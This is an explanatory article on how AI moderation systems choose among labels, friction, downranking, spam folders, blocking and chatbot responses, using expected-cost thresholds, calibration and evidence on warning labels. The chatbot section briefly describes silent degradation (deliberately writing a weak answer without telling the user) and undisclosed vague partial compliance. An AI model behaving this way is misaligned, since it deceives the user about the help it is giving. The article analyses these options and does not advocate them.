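# Choosing among refusal, warnings, downranking and routing when an AI judges content harmful

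## What can an AI do with content it judges harmful?

Content moderation is the practice of deciding what an online service will carry and on what terms. AI systems now do much of this work. They rank posts and identify rule violations in social media feeds, filter spam and fraud from email, and judge both users' requests and their own planned answers in chatbot conversations. A system that judges content harmful must still choose an action, which here means anything it does with content after judging it, from delivering it unchanged to blocking it.

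Suppose a small property fund emails someone it has never contacted before, offers an investment paying 9% a year and asks for an answer by Friday. Plenty of fraudulent emails look like this, and so do some from honest but pushy funds. The mail filter estimates a 40% chance of fraud.

The filter could deliver the message unchanged and leave the recipient to judge it. It could attach a label, a warning or note on content that stays available. Gmail does this for unfamiliar senders. *Gmail Warning Banners / Reporting Suspicious email*, a help page from the university SJU, describes a yellow banner with the choices "Looks safe" and "Report phishing". The filter could add friction, an extra step or delay, by making the recipient confirm before the fund's link opens. In an inbox sorted by importance, it could downrank the email, placing it low enough that the recipient may not reach it before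 Friday.

Folder routing would move the message to the spam folder, where the recipient can still open it. Gmail puts a warning at the top of each message there to explain why it is in the folder, according to Google's *Report spam in Gmail*, and the recipient can move a message out with the "Not spam" button. Gmail permanently deletes messages after 30 days in the folder, according to Stony Brook University's *Moving a Gmail Message Out of Trash or Spam*. Blocking, the harshest option, stops the email from reaching the recipient at all.

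When the fund's manager first asks a chatbot to write the email, the chatbot can write it or give a hard refusal, which declines outright and offers nothing useful instead. It can also comply in part, perhaps by explaining what an honest investment offer should disclose while leaving out the sales copy and the deadline. In model fallback, the company running the chatbot passes the request to a different and usually less capable model, as Anthropic does with some flagged requests. In silent degradation, the chatbot deliberately writes a weak email without telling the manager.

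### Who pays for a mistake

A mail filter judges what one person sends to another, while a chatbot judges the request of the person it is talking to, or its own draft answer. Both can make false positives (treating harmless content as harmful) and false negatives (treating harmful content as harmless), but their errors affect different people.

If the filter wrongly buries an honest offer, the fund loses a reader and the recipient loses an offer they might have wanted. If it lets a fraud through, it can harm the recipient and sometimes a bystander. Jeff Horwitz's Pulitzer Prize-winning reporting for Reuters (2025) described how a hacker took over a Royal Canadian Air Force recruiter's Facebook account to promote a cryptocurrency scam. The recruiter estimated that Meta, Facebook's owner, received more than 100 reports about the account. Before Meta took it offline, a former colleague had lost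 C$40,000 and at least four other military colleagues had fallen for the scam. The recruiter had neither sent nor received the messages, but she lost the trust of people she knew because of the false negative.

A wrongful refusal by the chatbot affects the requester, who knows about it at once and can rephrase. A wrongful answer usually affects someone outside the conversation, in this case the people who receive the fund's email, and they may never learn that a chatbot wrote it. A company that listens mainly to its users will therefore hear much more about wrongful refusals than about wrongful answers, so complaints are a poor guide to which mistake is more common.

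The recipient of a suspicious email might paste it into a chatbot and ask whether to invest. The text is still suspect, but the person's purpose matters as much as the content, and refusing to discuss the email would leave the likely victim without help.

### The actions side by side

In the table, the affected people are the sender and the recipient in a feed or inbox, and the requester in a chatbot.

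| Action | Where it happens | Reversible? | Can the affected people see it? | Access left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged delivery | All three settings | Yes, the service can still act later | Nothing to see | Full |
| Label | Fact-check note on a post; banner on an email; caution beside a chatbot's answer | Yes | Recipient or requester yes; sender not always | Full |
| Friction | Click-through screen or sharing limit on a post; extra click before an email's link opens; question before a chatbot answers | Yes | Yes, for whoever meets the extra step | Full, after a step |
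| Downranking | Lower place in a feed or sorted inbox | Yes, though the lost audience may not return | Seldom | Full for anyone who looks for it; fewer people come across it |
| Folder routing | Spam or junk folder | Yes, for a limited time | Recipient yes, on checking the folder; sender no | Full, but out of the way |
| Blocking | Removed post; quarantined or deleted email | Often for removal and quarantine; not for deletion | Varies; silent deletion hides it from both sides | None |
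| Hard refusal | Chatbot | Yes, the user can rephrase or go elsewhere | Yes | None from that model |
| Partial compliance | Chatbot | Yes, the user can ask for more | Only if the answer mentions the gap | General information |
| Model fallback | Chatbot | Yes, the first model can take later requests | Only if the service tells the user | An answer, usually from a weaker model |
| Silent degradation | Chatbot | In principle, but the user has no reason to ask | No | A worse answer that passes for a full one |

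Partial compliance can be hidden from the user or disclosed. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorts chatbot replies into five kinds: a bare refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to related but safer material, partial compliance and full compliance. It defines partial compliance as a reply that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", with no statement that the model is holding anything back. Under that definition, the user cannot see the action, and it comes close to silent degradation. But a chatbot can also give the same general information and say what it has left out, so that the user can object.

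Partial answers also seem uncommon. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models complied fully in 17% of cases and partially in 4%. The 4% figure depends on a strict definition, which counts a reply as partial only if it delivers a recognizable part of what the user asked for. A reply that withholds the requested text but gives substantial help of another kind counts as non-compliance. In 2% of cases, a safety filter blocked the request and returned only a software error.

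### From a score to an action

Most of these actions rely on a classifier, a model that estimates whether content belongs to a category such as spam or dangerous biology. It typically outputs a number between 0 and 1, read as a probability, and the system acts only if that number is above a set threshold. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of two emails that score 0.99 and 0.51 for spam. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first.

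Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. According to Google's example, the midpoint of 0.5 works badly when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, or when harmful content is very rare, say 0.01% of all email.

All of this assumes that the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the items it scores at 30% really are harmful. Suppose the filter in the investment case is well calibrated and has scored 1,000 emails at 40%. Then about 400 are frauds and 600 are legitimate. Blocking them all would block 600 legitimate emails, and delivering them all without comment would let 400 frauds through. Avoiding these two outcomes is the main reason to have intermediate options. If the filter is badly calibrated and only 5% of the emails are frauds, even mild warnings will mostly be false alarms.

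A system that can take several actions can set a different threshold for each. Horwitz found in internal Meta documents that the company banned an advertiser only when its automated systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged likely scammers below that threshold more to win ad auctions. If the scores were well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 advertisers scored at 90% would be fraudsters, and all 100 could keep advertising at a higher price. The surcharge does not warn the people who see the ads. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents gave a selective view of the company's approach and that the surcharge was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. He said that testing after Meta introduced the surcharge showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

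Email filters also vary the action by the type of harm. Microsoft gives each message a spam confidence level. Levels 5 and 6 count as spam and levels 7 to 9 as high-confidence spam, and by default both go to the Junk folder. Suspected phishing, which is mail that tries to trick people into giving up passwords or card numbers, goes by default to quarantine, a holding area outside the mailbox. Recipients can at most request the release of a high-confidence phishing message. Messages stay in quarantine for between 1 and 30 days and are then deleted. For most verdicts, an administrator can choose silent deletion instead. What happens to the investment email would therefore depend on whether the filter classified it as spam or phishing, and with what level of confidence.

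### From take-down to graduated responses

Much of the public debate about social media long assumed that a platform could only host a post or remove it. Saltz and Leibowicz (2021), in *Fact-Checks, Info Hubs, and Shadow-Bans*, report this as the "false take-down/leave-up binary". The legal scholar Goldman (2021), in *Content Moderation Remedies*, traces the habit to early internet law, especially the American copyright statute known as the DMCA and the European Union's E-Commerce Directive. Removal suited lawmakers because they could describe it in a sentence, every service could do it, and anyone could check that it had happened.

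Facebook began using three options in 2016, according to *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (Rosen and Lyons, 2019). *The Three-Part Recipe for Cleaning up Your News Feed* (Lyons, 2018) described them briefly for the public. Facebook removes content that breaks its rules, such as hate speech. It reduces the spread of content that breaks no rule but that users say they dislike, such as clickbait. It informs people by adding context, such as a button that shows a publisher's Wikipedia entry and the age of its website. Meta's *Taking action* still includes all three options, and users in the United States can now add context to posts too.

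Meta's *Reducing the distribution of problematic content*, updated in April 2025, lists misinformation, posts by creators who repeatedly break the rules, and links to slow-loading websites as content to "reduce". Reducing the first two looks like a penalty, while reducing the third looks like ordinary quality control. An author whose post drops in the feed may have no way to tell which one applied.

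In May 2019, three services responded differently to a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, that had been slowed down to make her seem drunk. Twitter left the video up and YouTube removed it. Facebook kept it but showed people who were about to share it a notice with links to fact-checks, and was heavily criticized for not going further. Goldman starts from this episode and catalogues about three dozen remedies that at least one service had used, including some unusual ones, such as a blog's policy of removing the vowels from offensive comments. The remedies fall into five groups: actions on a piece of content, actions on an account, limits on visibility, financial penalties, and a miscellaneous group that ranges from reporting users to the police to asking them for an apology.

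Goldman argues against relying on removal partly because of the collateral damage. Deleting a post breaks links to it, leaves replies without context and can destroy evidence that victims of harassment want to keep. Goldman also argues for proportionate remedies, imagining a severity scale from 0 to 100 with automatic removal above some point and milder remedies, scaled to severity, below it. Milder remedies also suit cases where a service suspects a violation but cannot prove it. They limit the damage from false positives, allow time for more facts to emerge, and give less power to people who file bogus complaints to get someone else's work taken down.

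Severity and confidence can favor different responses, though. If a message has a one-in-ten chance of emptying someone's savings, the potential harm is severe but confidence is low, and Goldman's scale has no rule for combining the two. The rule has to be based on the consequences of each mistake, which are covered in the next section.

*A dual typology of social media interventions and deterrence mechanisms against misinformation* (Karami, 2025) goes beyond a scale of severity by sorting actions by purpose (to coerce, restrict, persuade or a mixture) and by perceptibility, meaning how noticeable they are to users. Removal is coercive and warnings are persuasive, and both are highly perceptible. Downranking is restrictive and hard to perceive. The typology also covers combinations of actions. A composite intervention applies several actions to one target, as when Reddit puts a community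 behind a warning page and also drops it from search results. A multimodal intervention coordinates actions across posts, accounts and whole communities.

Karami's piece is a commentary with no new data, and the link it draws to deterrence is weak in places, since an author who never notices a penalty can hardly learn from it. But the separation is useful because an action can be mild and still be hard to challenge if nobody knows it happened. Saltz and Leibowicz similarly observe that users may suspect downranking without being able to confirm it. Combining actions makes their separate effects harder to measure. When Facebook adds a fact-check label, it also downranks the post, so a drop in sharing after labeling does not show that the label persuaded anyone.

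### Four tests

Neither typology shows which action works best. Comparing the actions takes at least four tests, and an action can do well on one and badly on another.

User welfare is whether people end up better off, counting both those the action protects and those it hinders. For the investment email, this means weighing the money kept from a fraudster against the good offers missed and the time spent on warnings. Assessing the harm from errors means considering how bad each mistake is, how often it happens and whom it affects. Gaming is how people adapt once they learn how the system behaves. A fraudster can drop the Friday deadline if deadlines trigger the filter, and a user can reword a request after a refusal.

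Contestability is how far the people affected by a decision can learn of it, understand the reason and get it reversed. Gmail's decision to send an email to spam is fairly easy for the recipient to contest, since they can read the warning and press a button to reverse the decision, but it is hard for an honest fund that sent the email, because the fund gets no notice and may conclude that the recipient was not interested.

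## How do the costs of mistakes determine the best action?

A 40% chance of fraud does not settle what the mail filter should do with the property fund's email. The answer also depends on how much a fraud would take from the recipient and how much an honest offer is worth to them. Decision theory has a standard way to combine these. Give every action two costs, one for the case where the content is harmful and one for the case where it is harmless. If p is the probability of harm, the expected cost of an action is

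p × (cost if harmful) + (1 − p) × (cost if harmless)

and the best action is the one with the lowest expected cost. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states this rule for classifiers in general. It can favor treating an email as a fraud even when the email is probably honest, if a missed fraud is bad enough.

Only the relative sizes of the costs matter, so they don't need to be in any particular unit. Multiplying every cost by the same positive number leaves the best decision unchanged (LMU, *Advanced Machine Learning* slides).

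### A worked example

The costs in this table are invented. Delivering a fraudulent email without a label costs 100. A label reduces that to 60, because some recipients heed it, but costs 2 in irritation when the email is honest. The spam folder reduces the cost of a fraud to 10, since a few people will still open the message, but costs 15 when an honest offer goes unread. Blocking prevents all the harm from a fraud but costs 60 when the email is honest.

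| Action | Cost if harmful | Cost if harmless | Expected cost at p = 0.02 | At p = 0.10 | At p = 0.40 | At p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 100 | 0 | **2.0** | 10.0 | 40.0 | 90.0 |
| Label | 60 | 2 | 3.2 | **7.8** | 25.2 | 54.2 |
| Folder | 10 | 15 | 14.9 | 14.5 | **13.0** | 10.5 |
| Block | 0 | 60 | 58.8 | 54.0 | 36.0 | **6.0** |

The best action changes at the values of p where two neighboring actions have the same expected cost. Delivering costs 100p and labeling costs 60p + 2(1 − p), and these are equal when 42p = 2, or p is about 0.05. By the same calculation, the best action changes from label to folder at about 0.21 and from folder to block at about 0.82. The fund's email has a p of 0.40, so it goes to the folder, at an expected cost of 13. A filter that could only deliver or block would block it, at an expected cost of 36.

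If the harm costs were ten times higher, as when the recipient could lose a pension instead of a small deposit, the probabilities at which the best action changes would fall to about 0.005, 0.025 and 0.31, and the filter should block the same email on the same evidence. A message with a one-in-ten chance of being a ruinous fraud would go to the folder, whereas at the original stakes it would have received a label. This method combines severity with confidence, which Goldman's severity scale had no way to do.

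Suppose instead that the label cuts the harm only from 100 to 95. Then labeling is never the best action at any probability. Delivering has a lower expected cost than labeling up to p = 0.29, but the folder has the lowest expected cost of the three from p = 0.14. With the other costs unchanged, a label has to prevent more than 12% of the harm to be worth using at all. If it irritates people more, and costs 5 on honest mail instead of 2, it has to prevent more than 30%.

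A label or other middle action must be shown to work before a company uses it for doubtful cases. A mild action with no effect lets nearly all the harm through and slightly burdens all the harmless content. The next section therefore covers the measured effects of labels. A company can also use the costs of mistakes as rewards when it trains a model to choose among actions.

### The early version in spam filtering

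Spam researchers had a two-action form of this rule by 2000. In *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues (2000) assumed that blocking a legitimate message is λ times as bad as letting a spam message through. If p is the probability that a message is spam, blocking it has an expected cost of λ(1 − p) and delivering it has an expected cost of p, so the filter should block only when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ).

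They set λ according to what happens to a message after the filter catches it:

| What happens to a caught message | λ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The filter flags it and leaves it in the mailbox | 1 | 0.5 |
| The filter returns it, asking the sender to try a private address | 9 | 0.9 |
| The filter deletes it | 999 | 0.999 |

The returned message would carry a riddle, such as asking for the capital of France, to keep out spammers' automatic replies. The weight of 9 reflects the extra work for an honest sender. A companion paper, *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000), notes that a weight of 1 may be acceptable if the recipient does not care about the sender's trouble. So the threshold can drop from 0.9 to 0.5 solely because the sender's trouble is ignored. A filter that considers only the recipient's interests will treat the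 property fund more harshly than one that also considers the fund's.

The companion paper also tested a simple word-based classifier on 2,893 messages, 481 of them spam. It divided the cost of having no filter by the cost of having one, so a score below 1 means people would be better off without the filter. The best setups scored 5.66 at a weight of 1, where losing a legitimate message counts the same as letting one spam message through, and 3.94 at a weight of 9. At a weight of 999, several scored 0.23, even though more than 99% of the messages they blocked were spam. They lost only about two of the 2,412 legitimate messages, but at that weight even one loss outweighs the benefit of catching all 481 spam messages. A few setups scored above 1 at that weight because they lost no legitimate messages, but this happened only when the classifier used exactly 300 words, and nobody could count on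 finding that setting in practice. The researchers concluded that the filter was not viable if it deleted mail but was clearly useful if it had a safety net.

The formula also works in reverse, so any threshold t implies a weight of t/(1 − t). Meta's 95% threshold for banning an advertiser, which Horwitz reported, implies that a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudster in place. This calculation assumes that the scores are accurate and that the choice is between banning and doing nothing, and it doesn't show that anyone at Meta believed the ratio. The surcharge complicates the calculation because it gave Meta a third option.

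### When to ask a human

A system that is unsure can also hand the case to a person. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for a classifier that may decline to classify, now called the reject option. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If a mistake in either direction costs 1 and declining costs c, the system should decline whenever p, the probability that the content is harmful, lies between c and 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the system decides alone when p is below 0.2 or above 0.8 and sends everything in between to a person.

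The rule comes from comparing expected costs. Guessing "harmless" has an expected cost of p, guessing "harmful" has an expected cost of 1 − p, and asking for a review always costs c. Asking is best when c is smaller than both p and 1 − p. One of those two is always 0.5 or less, so asking is never best if a review costs more than half as much as a mistake.

If the email example also includes a reviewer who is always right and costs 12 per message, review is the best action for p between about 0.17 and 0.60, where the label or the folder was best before. At a cost of 14, review is never best, because the folder does well enough on doubtful mail. The case for human review therefore depends on which other actions are available as well as on the reviewer's cost.

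Human reviewers cost much more than software. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 1,500 short videos that advertisers might want to avoid. Professional reviewers cost $974, or about 65 cents a video, and scored 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, a small and now dated model, cost $28 and scored 0.91. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because a senior colleague graded them by checking a sample of their reviews.

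Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, tried to save money by sending only the riskier cases to human reviewers. They set the cost of a review at about 0.64 times the cost of a mistake, counting reviewers' wages for the first and lost customers for the second. On a set of text posts that GPT-4o-mini had judged, using no human review cost $127. A simple rule based on the model's confidence sent 38% of cases to review and raised the cost to $138. A second model, trained to predict GPT-4o-mini's errors, sent 16% and reduced the reported cost to $38.

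That last figure overstates the benefit of review because the cost formula counts it twice. The formula charges for each mistake that gets through, but also subtracts the cost of each mistake that a reviewer catches. If the benefit is counted once, the same results come to roughly $123, barely below the cost of never asking a human. This is about what one would expect from Chow's rule when a review costs 0.64. The experiment still shows that better predictions of error make review cheaper, but the case for asking a human is much stronger where a mistake costs many times as much as a review.

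The best action also depends on why the system is unsure. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates ambiguity from novelty. An ambiguous email resembles both frauds and honest offers, while a novel one resembles nothing in the training data. Chow's rule handles ambiguity. But the classifier may give a novel email a confident score with no basis, and a rule based only on the score will then never send that email to a person.

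### When the probability is wrong

The reasoning so far assumes that p is accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and current models' estimates contain large errors. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose open models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and found all six overconfident. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, and OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones.

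Temperature scaling is a simple way to partly correct overconfident scores. It divides a model's log-odds by a single number, fitted on examples with known answers, which pulls every score toward 0.5. It cut the calibration error of Hu's models by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The fitted numbers ranged from 2.7 to 9, which would lower a raw score of 0.95 to between 0.75 and 0.58.

Hu notes that the repair changes none of the models' decisions. That is true when the decision depends only on whether p is above or below one half, but the repair changes many decisions when there are several actions to choose from. In the email example, a score of 0.95 means blocking the email, while a score from 0.58 to 0.75 means sending it to the folder. A service that wants the benefit of intermediate actions therefore can't tolerate an overconfident classifier, though one that uses only a single threshold at 0.5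 can.

A different error, the base-rate fallacy, comes from ignoring how rare fraud is. Suppose a filter catches 95% of frauds and wrongly flags 5% of honest messages, and one message in 1,000 is a fraud. Out of 100,000 messages, it flags 95 frauds and 4,995 honest ones. Under 2% of the flagged messages are frauds, so it would be a mistake to treat each flag as 95% certain.

This mistake is easy to make with safety classifiers because their makers usually train and test them on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well a text fits the descriptions "unsafe" and "safe". Its default threshold assumes that unsafe and safe texts are equally common. On that assumption, a score of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 that the text is harmful. If only 1% of real traffic is harmful, the odds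 drop to 19 to 99, or about 16%, and the right action in the worked example changes from blocking to labelling. Temperature scaling can't fix this because it never moves a score from one side of 50% to the other. The operator has to estimate how common harm is in its own traffic and adjust for it.

The effect can be large enough that using a classifier is worse than flagging nothing. Hu offers a formula that weighs each model's false alarms and misses by how common harm is. When 5% of content is harmful and both mistakes cost the same, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest cost of the six models, at about 0.12 per item, but flagging nothing would cost only 0.05. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, flagging nothing costs 0.50. Five of the six models then do better, though OLMo is no longer the best. Llama-3.1-8B still does worse, at about 0.84, because it raises many false alarms. *PreAct-Bench*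 (2026), which tests models as monitors that try to predict unethical behavior, assumed that such behavior occurs in 8% of cases. No model met the standard it described as lenient, which was to miss no more than a quarter of the bad cases and be right in at least 70% of alarms.

Harm of any one kind is even rarer on social media. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that violent and graphic content made up about 0.09% of what people saw on Facebook in early 2025, up from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024. Meta said it had halved its enforcement mistakes over the same period, and attributed the rise partly to its effort to reduce mistakes and partly to people sharing more such content. Whether this was a good trade depends on how much harm a wrongful removal does compared with showing someone a violent video, which the percentages don't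 measure.

Meta's error figures also vary widely with the denominator. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the share of enforcement actions that were correct at around 91% on Facebook, so about one action in eleven was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in a quarter, but people produced hundreds of billions of posts, so this could still be more than 100 million mistakes. The number of false positives then more than doubled in the last quarter of 2025. Meta's *False Positive Volume* explains that this number can grow with no change in accuracy if the company acts on more content. Even the 91% is of limited help for setting thresholds because it is an average, while a change in the threshold would affect the cases just above it, where mistakes are presumably more common.

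### When people disagree about what is harmful

Checking a classifier's calibration requires right answers to compare its estimates against. Fraud cases usually have one, such as whether a fund exists. For hate speech or cruelty, the right answer is often whatever a few reviewers decided. Meta's *Precision metric* says that two people check some of its samples, with a third breaking any tie, and that labelers make mistakes. A classifier trained on labels like these estimates the chance that reviewers would object. If it gives a post 60%, more investigation helps if the facts are unclear, but not if the facts are clear and 60% of reviewers would call the post hateful.

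Bachar and colleagues built this distinction into their system. Besides "yes" and "no", the model had one output for inconclusive evidence, for example when a video had no transcript, and another for an inconclusive policy definition. They proposed sending cases of the first kind to senior reviewers and using the second kind to revise the policy. This seems right to me, because even a skilled reviewer can't look up an answer that the rules don't contain.

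Classifiers also use their makers' definitions of harm. In Hu's tests, ShieldGemma, a dedicated safety classifier, missed 50% of the harmful items, largely because its policy covers only four types of harm and many of the missed items fell outside it. Operators can learn little from such a model's probability until they know which policy it refers to.

People can agree on the probability of harm and still disagree about the costs of mistakes. Someone living on a pension and someone with money to spare may both accept that the fund's email has a 40% chance of being a fraud. On the figures above, the pensioner should want it blocked, while the wealthier person should want it in the spam folder. A service that applies one set of costs to everyone favors one of them, even if it never wrote those costs down.

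### Should every harm have a price?

Some critics would reject this rule entirely because it makes everything exchangeable, so enough small conveniences can outweigh any harm, however terrible. It also adds up costs that fall on different people. If a filter deletes someone's job offer, that person gains nothing from the spam other people were spared, and may feel that their right to receive their own mail should not be weighed against other people's convenience.

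The objection also has a practical version. Suppose helping with a biological attack is 10 million times as bad as refusing a harmless biology question. Under the rule, the AI should then answer whenever the chance of an attack is below about one in 10 million. No classifier can distinguish that chance from one in 100,000, so the decision depends on a probability that nobody knows.

Those who favor assigning explicit costs to mistakes can reply that every threshold, including Meta's 95%, already implies such costs, and that it's better to state them openly. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a service can avoid trade-offs by not stating them, but not to someone who thinks a few acts should be ruled out whatever the costs.

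A common compromise is to set fixed limits and weigh harms only within them. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026, asks the company's model to weigh competing values when avoiding harm, but also lists hard constraints, such as never giving significant help to a bioweapons attack. Anthropic's stated reason, in a passage of the constitution that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, is its worry that "our efforts to give Claude good enough ethical values will fail". The constraints protect against a model that weighs values badly, so even someone who thinks every harm can be weighed against other values could want them.

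Limits can also protect rights by ruling out an action instead of an outcome. An email service could promise never to delete a message without leaving the recipient a way to find it. In the worked example, this promise rules out blocking, so moving the message to the folder becomes the best action whenever p is above 0.21. At p = 0.90, the promise raises the expected cost from 6 to 10.5, but the service no longer reconsiders the recipient's right with every message.

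A fixed limit doesn't remove the uncertainty about which cases fall under it. A model that must never help with a bioweapon still has to judge whether a question about how viruses spread comes from a student or an attacker. If it refuses whenever there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the asker is an attacker, it will turn away many students, and if it waits until it is nearly certain, it will help some attackers. Applying the limit still requires a probability threshold, so fixed limits work best where the forbidden case is narrow and easy to recognize.

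## Do warnings and added steps change what people believe and do?

In the invented fraud example, a label was worth using only if it prevented more than 12% of the harm. Most measurements of labels' effects come from a different problem, false news on social media, where researchers compare how many people believe or share a false post with and without a warning.

*Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Participants judged a mix of true and false news posts, and a randomly chosen group saw fact-checkers' warnings on most of the false ones. The warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. These are relative reductions, so if 30 people in 100 would have believed a headline without a warning, about 22 would still believe it with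 one.

In these experiments, labels had a smaller effect on people who distrust fact-checkers, but still reduced their belief by 12.9% and their sharing by 16.7% (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work*, 2024). Some researchers had feared that labels would backfire with this group. An earlier review by the same pair, *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (Martel and Rand, 2023), also concluded that labels generally work across party lines, though the size of the benefit depends on the design and the content.

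These results come from surveys, where people say what they believe or would share within moments of seeing the label. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (Grady, Ditto and Loftus, 2021) found that warnings helped briefly, but partisan bias returned with time. Wording also matters. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief in a post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27, although the difference between the first two could be due to chance. The evidence on which source a warning should name is mixed. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) cites one experiment in which labels credited to fact-checkers deterred sharing more than labels credited to an AI, a drawback for a service whose AI made the judgment.

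### What people infer from a missing label

Labeling some posts can also change how people see unlabeled posts. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) argue that readers may take a missing warning as a sign that somebody checked the post and found nothing wrong.

Readers can be rational to treat a missing label as evidence that a headline is true. Suppose a reader thinks a headline is as likely to be true as false, and believes that fact-checkers examine three-quarters of all headlines, never make mistakes and label every falsehood they find. Out of 100 such headlines, the reader should expect 50 to be true and carry no label, and 12.5 to be false but unchecked, so a headline with no label has an 80% chance of being true. If the reader believes that fact-checkers examine only a tenth of headlines, the chance is about 53%. Readers who overestimate how many headlines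 are checked will therefore trust unlabeled ones too much.

Pennycook and colleagues ran two experiments on how warnings on some false headlines affect people's responses to the unmarked ones. In the first, 5,271 people rated headlines from 0 (not at all accurate) to 1 (very accurate), and some of them saw a "disputed" tag on half of the false headlines. False headlines averaged 0.220 when no tags were used. When tags were used, tagged false headlines averaged 0.187 and untagged ones 0.229. The second experiment asked 1,568 social media users what they would share, and some of them saw a red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines. Willingness to share a false headline was 29.8% when no stamps were used. When stamps were used, it was 16.1% for stamped false headlines and 36.2% for unstamped ones. When the researchers also stamped three-quarters of the true headlines "TRUE",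 the effect on unstamped headlines disappeared and even reversed slightly.

Based on the figures from the second experiment, stamps reduce the total sharing of falsehoods only if at least about a third of the falsehoods are stamped. Below that, the extra sharing of unstamped falsehoods outweighs the benefit. The threshold is probably lower in real feeds, because the researchers had told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, and few people would expect Facebook to check that many. A service that labels little of its content still has a good reason to tell users that.

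A more recent experiment found a similar side effect with "AI-Generated" labels, which don't indicate whether a claim is true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 posts each, combining true and false claims with human-made and AI-generated images. When the AI images were labeled, people correctly rejected 84.9% of the false claims shown with them, compared with 82.1% without labels. But they also became more likely to believe false claims with unlabeled human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with labeled AI images. Their overall ability to tell true from false fell slightly, and the drop was barely statistically significant. The participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut for "false" instead of thinking harder about each claim.

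### Community Notes on X

The largest real-world test of labels is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, and X shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Organized groups can exploit this requirement.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. They compared each post that received a public note with a weighted blend of posts that had been growing in the same way but never received one. After a note appeared, reposts fell by 46.1%, likes by 44.1%, replies by 21.9% and views by 13.5%. Over the posts' whole lifetime, reposts fell by only 11.6% and views by 5.5%, because most of the activity came before the note.

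| Time from post to note | Fewer reposts after the note | Fewer reposts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Speed may not explain the whole pattern, because posts that get fast notes may differ from others in ways that also affect the result. The slowest notes may even have drawn new attention to old posts, since after those notes views grew 13.6% more than expected and replies grew 27.0% more than expected.

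Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, covered a longer period and found a larger effect. The University of Giessen's summary of the same title gives the published figure as a 61.2% drop in later reposts. The two studies' results are closer for the months that Slaughter and colleagues studied, when Chuai and colleagues' estimates lie between 46% and 55%. Those estimates rise to about 70% by mid-2024. Both studies also identify delay as a weakness. In Chuai and colleagues' data, the median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, but posts with notes had received half of their first 36 hours' reposts after 6.25 hours. Delay may also explain why *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) lists one analysis by the same group that found a large effect and another that found no effect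 on engagement.

Most proposed notes never appear. In Slaughter and colleagues' sample, only 16.9% of posts with a proposed note ever showed one. If every post had the same reach, an 11.6% cut on 16.9% of posts would remove about 2% of the reposts. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, since posts that get notes tend to be more popular. More recently, *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X publishes 9% of notes, after an average wait of 26 hours, and cites a figure of 6% for Meta's version. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of the notes X displayed up to July 2024 later disappeared as more ratings came in.

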